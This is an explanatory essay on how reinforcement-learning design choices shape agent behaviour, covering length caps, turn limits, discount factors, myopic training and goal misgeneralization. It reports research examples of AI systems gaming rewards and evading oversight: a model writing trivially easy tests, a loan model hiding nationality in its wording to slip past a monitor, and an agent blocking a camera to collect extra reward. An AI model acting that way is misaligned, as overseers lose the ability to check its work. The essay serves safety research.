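By default, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored answers cut off at the length limit as failures. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so sound reasoning that needed a few hundred more tokens scored the same as nonsense. Leaving the cut-off answers out of the update (overlong filtering) raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. Another change to the algorithm raised it to 38, and a graded penalty for long answers then raised it to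 41. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. *DAPO* added these changes one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

Scoring unfinished answers as wrong also changes how a model writes. The developers of Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models, measured this with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a simple formula for what happens. For each question,

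expected reward = P(the answer finishes) × P(it is correct, given that it finishes)

Training can increase either factor. At the start, about 40% of answers hit the cap. Over the first 100 training steps, this share dropped sharply and the average reward rose, while the accuracy of the finished answers fell. For example, if the share of answers that finish rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the average reward rises from 0.42 to 0.54. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from harder questions, whose answers used to exceed the cap and now count among the finished ones.

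The model kept its answers short even after the cap was raised for testing. Given room for 32,000 tokens, it used an average of 5,400, while the model the developers had started from used 12,500 and had similar accuracy on AIME 2024. But when the developers continued training with a higher cap, both length and accuracy went up.

The same team also tried ignoring unfinished answers during training. The finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers hit the cap and overall training accuracy fell. The report says this appeared to be "a form of reward hacking". A likely explanation is that training discouraged wrong answers but not unfinished ones, so running past the cap became a way to avoid being marked wrong. With room for 32,000 tokens, models trained with and without the filter were equally accurate.

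Other studies agree more about the effect on length than about the effect on accuracy:

- *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither filtering nor the graded penalty helped a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, and that filtering produced the longest answers.
- Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code. The more unfinished answers they ignored, the faster length grew towards the cap. Ignoring all of them gave a quick improvement followed by a decline. Ignoring a random portion, and never those that were just repeating themselves, gave a better final result.
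- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two options in the last stage of mathematics training. The model trained without the filter wrote more concisely and scored higher on all four benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3 points when it had room for 64,000 tokens.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which answers hit the cap. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering helped substantially at a cap of 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000. At the higher cap, the unfinished answers were largely repetitive text that would never have ended, so penalizing them does little harm. At the lower cap, more of them were reasoning that needed more tokens. Filtering also made answers longer at the 20,000-token cap but shorter at the 8,000-token cap.

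Some developers use a cap to get shorter answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if an answer is correct and within a length threshold, and 0 otherwise. A developer who only wants to save computing time, and scores unfinished answers as zero, applies the same rule. For example, the experiments in *PAEC* (2026) capped answers at 3,072 tokens because computing resources were limited, not to teach the model to be brief. About a tenth of the answers reached the cap at first, and the share fell as the model adapted.

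### Limits on the number of turns

Language models that work as agents act in turns. In each turn, the model issues a command or a search, receives the result and decides what to do next. The developer limits the number of turns in an episode, and a higher limit isn't always better. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns often led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and eventually to a collapse in training. Its method therefore starts with a low limit and raises it in phases. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that performance levels off beyond a certain number of turns. Its method sets the limit automatically by tracking the length that 90% of successful attempts stay under. This used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step and gave the best success rates in the paper's comparison.

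*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that multi-turn training mainly improves an agent's ability to recover from errors and keep going in long tasks, and does not uniformly improve its individual actions. A short test will therefore not reveal the trained agents' advantage, which depends on having enough turns to recover and continue. The paper proposes varying the turn limit during training.

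If the limit is a real budget, the lesson from Pardo and colleagues is that the agent should see how much of it remains. Several recent methods do this. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a search agent observes how many searches it has left. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) draws a new budget for each episode, writes it into the text the agent reads and updates it after every turn. Because the budget varies, the agent can't rely on a habit that suits only one limit.

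It matters whether the agent sees a count of tokens or the time elapsed. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that a token count is a fair substitute for time when a model only writes, but not when it has to wait for tools, since an agent that has written 200 tokens may have taken a second or an hour. A capable agent may also budget badly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The agents' general ability correlated at only about 0.35 with how well they judged their budgets, although training could improve the skill.

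### One reply or a whole conversation

A developer who trains a chatbot also has to decide whether an episode is one reply or a whole conversation. Standard training on human feedback scores each reply by itself. A clarifying question then looks worse than a confident answer, because the question only helps in later turns.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changed how much of the conversation the reward covers. For each candidate reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to w further turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each conversation's score is its success at the user's task plus an engagement rating from a language model judge, minus a penalty for length. With w = 0, the same measures apply to the reply alone.

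In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Reply B asks what the user wants. A judge of helpfulness prefers A. The combined score is slightly higher for B with w = 0 and much higher for B with w = 2 or 3, because the simulated conversation then reaches a correct program.

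Wu and colleagues then trained models with different values of w on a document-editing task. Training that looked ahead led to documents closer to the intended ones, shorter conversations and more engagement than training that scored only the immediate reply. This is their cleanest evidence on episode length, because the components of the score stayed the same. They chose w = 2 to balance quality against the amount of simulation required.

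The trained model also behaved differently on a task outside its training, a set of questions that included some ambiguous ones. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked more often when there was no need, and directly answered only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

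These last comparisons don't isolate the effect of a longer episode, because the original model wasn't trained on the combined score, which rewards engagement directly. The window of w turns is also itself a time limit. The method doesn't estimate what happens after the last simulated turn, so if a user would discover a mistake ten turns later, the discovery has no effect on the reward.

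## What does the discount factor say about what the designer wants?

The discount factor γ makes rewards count for less the later they arrive, so it determines how much immediate reward an agent will give up for a later one. It also sets a gradual horizon, whereas a time limit stops rewards from counting after a fixed step.

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 3 after 100 steps, but not both. The early reward is worth γ¹⁰ and the late one 3γ¹⁰⁰. They are equal when γ⁹⁰ = 1/3, which gives γ ≈ 0.988.

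| γ | 1 after 10 steps | 3 after 100 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.40 | The early reward |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.10 | The late reward |

A designer who changes γ from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore reverses the agent's behaviour without touching the reward function.

The discount also applies per step, not per second. A robot that acts 25 times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or four seconds. If the designer has it act 50 times a second for smoother movement, the same γ gives a horizon of two seconds. Keeping the horizon at four seconds would require a γ of about 0.995.

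### A preference or a risk

A constant γ makes an agent's preferences more consistent over time than many people's are. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the million. But if the offer is $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would rather wait the extra day. An agent with a constant γ can't switch like this. If γ is its discount per day, it waits whenever γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91, whatever the date, so it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

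A discount can also represent a risk. Suppose that rewards count in full, but that after each step the task ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward at step t only if the task has continued t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward is therefore

E[r₀] + γ E[r₁] + γ² E[r₂] + …

which is the discounted return. Every policy has the same expected return under both descriptions, so the same policy is best. A task of this kind lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.98 takes the early reward because it has only a 13% chance of still being in the task at step 100. With γ = 0.99 the chance is 37%, and a 37% chance of 3 is better than a 90% chance of 1.

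*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic view of discounting as partial termination, in which the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. Designers can then choose γ from facts about the task. If users of a service have a 1% chance of leaving at each step, γ = 0.99 is correct. If users can't leave, the same γ makes the agent behave as though they could.

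No single γ is right if the designer doesn't know the risk that the task will end at each step. If that risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the task initially has a 94.5% chance of continuing past the next step. If it is still running after 100 steps, the risk is almost certainly 1%, so the chance of continuing is close to 99%. The proper discount is therefore steep at first and shallower later. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by Sozou from 1998, show that one particular spread of possible risks leads to the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. Psychologists have found this pattern in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It explains why someone might take $1 million today over $1.1 million slightly later, but wait for the larger sum when both are about a year away. An agent can approximate the hyperbolic discount by learning values for many different γs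 at once and combining them.

### Part of the goal and part of the algorithm

Designers also adjust γ for reasons unrelated to preferences or risks. Zhao (2025) writes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that γ should ideally come from the task. In practice, agents with neural networks usually learn more stably with a γ below 1, so researchers lower it even when the goal involves no discounting.

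This means that the agent optimizes one quantity and its designer measures another. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the difference. Their measure of success was the plain sum of rewards over 12 steps. For each γ, they worked out the policy with the best discounted return and checked how far it fell short of the best possible score, a shortfall they call the metric gap. They describe three small grid tasks:

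- In one, the agent has to accept a small loss to reach a large reward later. A high γ gives the smallest gap.
- In another, the agent can collect a large reward and a small one. With a high γ, it goes for the large one first, by a route that leaves no time for the small one. With a low γ, it collects the small one first and gets both.
- In the last, wind pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time, and a harmful object lies nearby. An intermediate γ gives the best balance between the danger and a long detour. No γ closes the gap completely, because the best action depends on how many steps are left and the discounted objective takes no account of that.

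Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that the best γ depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The second task is a reason not to assume that a more far-sighted agent is closer to what the designer wants.

They also isolated the effect of γ on learning. In a corridor of 50 states, always going left is the best policy for every γ, so the metric gap is zero. An agent that stored a separate value for each state did well at every γ. But when the agent grouped neighbouring states together, its performance collapsed below a threshold γ, and wider groups raised that threshold.

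Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the poor performance of low γs to the uneven size of the differences in value between good and bad actions. At γ = 0.5, a reward 40 steps away has less than a trillionth of its original value, while a reward one step away keeps half. An approximation that has to cover both will fit the large differences and lose the small ones. Small differences alone don't seem to be the problem, since multiplying all rewards by 100 did not help. When they changed the algorithm to learn the logarithms of values, which evens out the differences, low γs worked much better. A designer who needs a high γ to train at all may therefore be using it to compensate for the algorithm rather than to express patience.

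A lower γ can also help when data is scarce. Machine learning practitioners use regularization, which means restricting what a model learns so that it doesn't fit random noise. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that reducing γ is exactly this for a family of algorithms that bootstrap. Suppose that the designer wants values for a discount factor γₑ but trains with a lower γ. The algorithm learns the same thing as if it had used γₑ with an added penalty of

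λ · V(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. If the designer wants 0.99 and uses 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls all value estimates towards zero and so dampens errors caused by too little data.

Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated 4×4 grids, where they wanted to estimate the values for γ = 0.99. With little data, using a lower γ gave significantly more accurate estimates. The lower γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly.

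Rathnam and colleagues proved that lowering γ leads to the same best policy as keeping the original γ and assuming that, with a fixed probability, the agent's action has no influence on the next state. For a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9, this probability is about 9%. The assumption is equivalent to a prior that is stronger for actions with more data, although regularization is most useful where data is scarce. They therefore propose setting the strength of regularization separately for each state and action.

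Rathnam and colleagues report that reduced or zero discount factors are common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data is limited. There may be a good statistical reason for this, but a treatment recommendation system with γ = 0 gives no weight to rewards or penalties that arrive after the current step. It will recommend a treatment that helps today and harms the patient next month, unless the immediate reward already reflects the harm.

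### Tasks that never end

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more fundamental objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. It concerns continuing tasks, such as controlling a data center's temperature, in which the agent acts indefinitely and nobody resets the environment.

In such tasks, an optimal policy is usually defined as one whose discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. If the agent can represent every policy, at least one meets this definition. But large problems require function approximation, which uses a neural network or another compact rule that can represent only some policies. Suppose a network can't distinguish two rooms and has to take the same action in both. Going left has a value of 10 from room A and 2 from room B, while going right has a value of 6 from A and 5 from B. Neither action is better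 in both rooms, so the definition doesn't identify a best policy.

The designer could break the deadlock by averaging the values over states, with a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues consider two obvious sets of weights. One is the distribution of start states, but an agent that runs for years may never return to where it started, so this gives too much importance to the beginning of its life. The other is the share of time that the policy spends in each state over the long run. With these weights, the expected reward on every future step is simply the policy's average reward per step, r̄. The weighted value is then

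r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ)

Here γ changes only the scale of the objective, not which policy is best. The designer might as well maximize the average reward directly, as Naik and colleagues recommend.

Ordinary algorithms don't maximize this weighted value, so γ still affects what they learn. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that arrives after five steps. If both choices take five steps in total, the second always gives twice the average reward, but an agent that compares discounted values prefers the first when γ is below about 0.84.

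One reply is to use a γ very close to 1. Naik and colleagues accept that every task with finitely many states and actions has a critical γ above which the best discounted policy also maximizes average reward. But this value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) agrees with their argument and adds that a high γ is most likely to work when the best action is clearly better than the next best.

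Another reply is that the designer can choose the weights. The objective J includes such weights because it averages over the training distribution and the start states. It therefore ranks all policies, and the objection does not apply to tasks with real episodes. Naik and colleagues allow that other weights could be useful in some applications, but note that the designer would have to give them to the agent as additional information. Designers do this when they choose start states, and for an agent with limited capacity, that choice can change which policy is best.

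Average reward can also misstate what the designer wants, because events that happen only a finite number of times don't affect it. If a robot destroys something valuable on its way to a good permanent routine, its long-run average is the same as if it had been careful. A designer who cares about such events needs a different objective, and discounting gives them at least some weight. Discounting is also appropriate if the task might end at any moment, because then it is not a continuing task in Naik and colleagues' sense.

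### Discounting in language model training

Published methods for training language models to reason usually don't discount within an answer. GRPO, in its standard form with one score per answer, gives every token the same credit regardless of its position, and so does DAPO. This amounts to γ = 1 up to the end of the answer and 0 beyond it, so only the end of the episode sets the horizon. Companies don't always publish the settings they use for their largest models, so their practice may differ.

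A per-token discount would put strong pressure on answer length. Even at γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token answer would be discounted to about 0.00005 of its value when measured from the first token. Developers who want shorter answers instead use caps and length penalties, whose effects are easier to see and control.

### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

A designer may want an agent to ignore the future. For example, a system that recommends news articles may be rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can improve its accuracy by making better predictions, but also by changing its users' tastes or driving away those who are hard to predict. Penalizing manipulation would require defining it, but with γ = 0 the system should gain nothing from influencing users in these ways, because the benefit would arrive only in later steps.

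Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated whether setting γ to 0 is enough. They built a simple test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
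|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its reward by 1/2 on the current step and raises its reward by 1 on the next. The net discounted gain is γ − 1/2, so cooperating increases the agent's return only if γ is greater than 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test because it shows that the agent isn't giving up current reward to get more later, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

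A basic learning algorithm with γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and randomly changes their settings. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0 and the rewards had not changed.

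The selection step explains this, because population-based training ranked the agents by their reward on the last step of each interval. An agent that cooperates throughout gets 0 on that step, and one that defects throughout gets −1/2, so the cooperator ranks higher and is more likely to be copied. The learning algorithm inside each agent gives no weight to future reward, but selection among agents favours those whose earlier actions raised their later reward.

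Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because behavior is correlated from one step to the next. Policies change gradually, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and is now getting the benefit. They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step.

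To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with γ = 0 and no selection among agents. The agent couldn't observe its previous action, so it estimated a single average reward for each action. Because the agent usually repeats itself, defecting mostly follows defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperating mostly follows cooperating, for a reward of 0. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. In three of the five runs that the paper presents in detail, the two estimates stayed close and the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

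This failure happened in 10 of all 30 runs, a lower rate than those five runs suggest. It also happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the failure shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even in one of the simplest learning algorithms.

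Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move each agent to a different copy after every step. If an agent cooperates, the next agent to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the agent that cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperation fell to near its level without population-based training, though it could still reach 20% with 10 agents and selection after every step. Context swapping also eliminated the failures in Q-learning. It worked in a second test too, in which a program could make a future prediction easier by making a bad one now.

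Context swapping did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become so different that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another.

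The simulation is crude, and its users are programmed to change, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real news site. The simpler tests are better evidence because they isolate the cause. They imply that the horizon depends on the whole training process, including any selection between agents. For example, if a company trains ten recommenders with γ = 0 and keeps the one whose users are most active a month later, it has selected for long-term influence.

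### Leaving foresight to the overseer

An agent with γ = 0 is of little use for tasks that need planning, unless the reward for each step already takes the future into account. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to supply this foresight through an overseer's judgement. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

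immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Mathematically this is training with γ = 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and only the combination earns an undeserved reward. Ordinary training reinforces the early action because of the reward that follows. Under MONA, later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, so the agent has no incentive to set up the hack, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

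Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

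In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but an English applicant's identical finances as worrying. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's decisions changed but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

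The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole and expresses this through a termination rule, which ends the episode when a camera detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. A fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

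MONA has several costs and limits, most of which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge:

- The agent will miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players, made a famous move that experts first took for a mistake, and MONA would probably not have learned it.
- It does nothing about tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.
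- The designer has to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

Approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. One experiment with the loan task based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

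Better foresight by the overseer can help only up to a point. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds the policy with the highest possible return under the original reward. But in Camera Dropbox, an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would approve of blocking the camera. The approval has to reflect what the designer wants, so MONA moves part of the problem of specifying intent from the reward to the overseer.

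The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that training several models with MONA and keeping the one with the highest total reward could favour the multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to discourage. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for more capable ones. They recommend trying closer monitoring first, but warn that training an agent over a full horizon against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, as happened in the loan task.

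Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. Using data released with the original study, Heath confirmed that an agent trained the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA and exact approval never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained to recognize intended and unintended behaviour. The best agent trained this way also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so it remains unclear whether learned approval would stop a fully trained agent from blocking the camera.

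## What does the training distribution leave undecided?

The time limit, the termination rule and the discount factor affect how much return a policy gets within a level. The training distribution determines how much each level counts. Written as an average over levels, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ Λ(λ) · V(π; λ)

where Λ(λ) is the probability of drawing level λ in training and V(π; λ) is the policy's expected return in it. Two policies that act identically in every training level therefore have the same J, however differently they behave elsewhere and however correct the reward is.

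The two policies may correspond to different goals, such as going to the cheese and going to the corner where the cheese usually is. The corner is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in all situations. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training level, the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### A coin at the end of the level

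The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as the designer likes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which always led to the coin in training.

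The agents collected some of the moved coins by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

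Langosco and colleagues then varied the training levels and kept the reward unchanged. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, the failure became far less common, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The 100,000 different layouts had not helped because the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, their agent went for the coin wherever it was.

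Such a small change isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

### Which goal does the agent learn?

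When two goals earn the same return, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that the agent achieves more often. In one of their tasks, an agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

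It is also hard to say exactly which goal an agent has learned, partly because different parts of the agent can learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels where the character could walk through the wall, it did so in all 114 cases, which fits "go right". But the part of the agent that estimates values gave its highest estimates to states just in front of the wall, which fits "go to the wall". Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates.

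In another experiment, the mouse learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about the shape. A reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is better, so here the designer's intent is missing from the reward as well as from the levels.

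Researchers have started to ask whether they can predict the outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 different training procedures, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those in training.

### How a time limit can hide a goal

The training distribution consists of the situations the agent meets, so other design choices can narrow it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent's reward is +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. A shield gives no reward but destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

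Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this. Starting some of the 25-step episodes without monsters would probably have worked too.

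Other characters in the environment can have the same effect. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe its own rewards. It collected so many penalties that it would have scored higher by standing still.

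### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a theory. They compare the intended goal with a proxy goal in each level separately. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible.

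The mouse is meant to find the cheese but may have learned to go to the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A maze with the cheese behind solid walls is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn any reward there. A maze with the cheese within reach but away from the corner is distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese.

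The definition is deliberately one-sided. It depends on whether pursuing the proxy reduces performance on the intended goal, because only then does training discourage the proxy. How well an agent pursuing the intended goal would perform on the proxy doesn't matter.

The theory describes the change from training to deployment by the share of levels that are distinguishing, which rises from α in training to β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

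### Why a good training score is not enough

Real training never finds exactly the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it finds some policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best possible. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

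V(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible − βC

Here V is the average return on the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

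Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and all deployment levels are (β = 1). An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the other 99% of training levels. Even if it earns 0 in the distinguishing ones, where a perfect agent would earn 1, its average training score is only 0.01 lower. In deployment, the same agent can lose the full 1. A designer who stops training when the score is within 0.01 of the best possible can't tell from the score which goal the agent has learned.

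The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, because it makes no assumption about which near-optimal policies training tends to find. It also suggests that training close enough to the optimum would rule the failure out. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average in training. With α = 0.01 and C = 0.9, training would exclude it by getting within 0.009 of the best possible score. Training has to get closer to that score when distinguishing levels are rarer.

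### Training against the worst case

The second theorem is about a different objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between its return and the best return possible there:

G(π; λ) = max V(π′; λ) − V(π; λ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Instead of maximizing average return, training can try to minimize the largest average regret that any distribution of levels could produce. This is minimax regret. It amounts to a game in which an adversary chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short and the agent learns to do better in them.

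Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the minimum in this game, then for every deployment distribution made up of the same set of levels,

V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible − ε

The proof takes three steps:

- If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
- A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε, whatever distribution the adversary chooses.
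- The deployment distribution is one that the adversary could have chosen.

Neither α nor β appears in the result. In the example above, the agent with the wrong goal has a regret of up to 1 in a distinguishing level, and this regret counts in full even if only one level in a million is distinguishing. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best for every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimum in this game.

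The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets only one try. The best it can do is guess, with a regret of 0.5 in each. The worst-case regret then can't fall below 0.5, so the objective doesn't reward the agent for reducing its regret below 0.5 in other levels, even ones it could solve perfectly. The bound loosens by the difference between the smallest regret achievable in the worst case and the smallest achievable in deployment.

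An adversary that maximizes regret avoids unsolvable mazes, because they have zero regret. One that minimizes the agent's return will choose them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return in the cheese maze, in most settings about 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels with the cheese in the corner, and the agents learned almost nothing.

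### Three tests in small mazes

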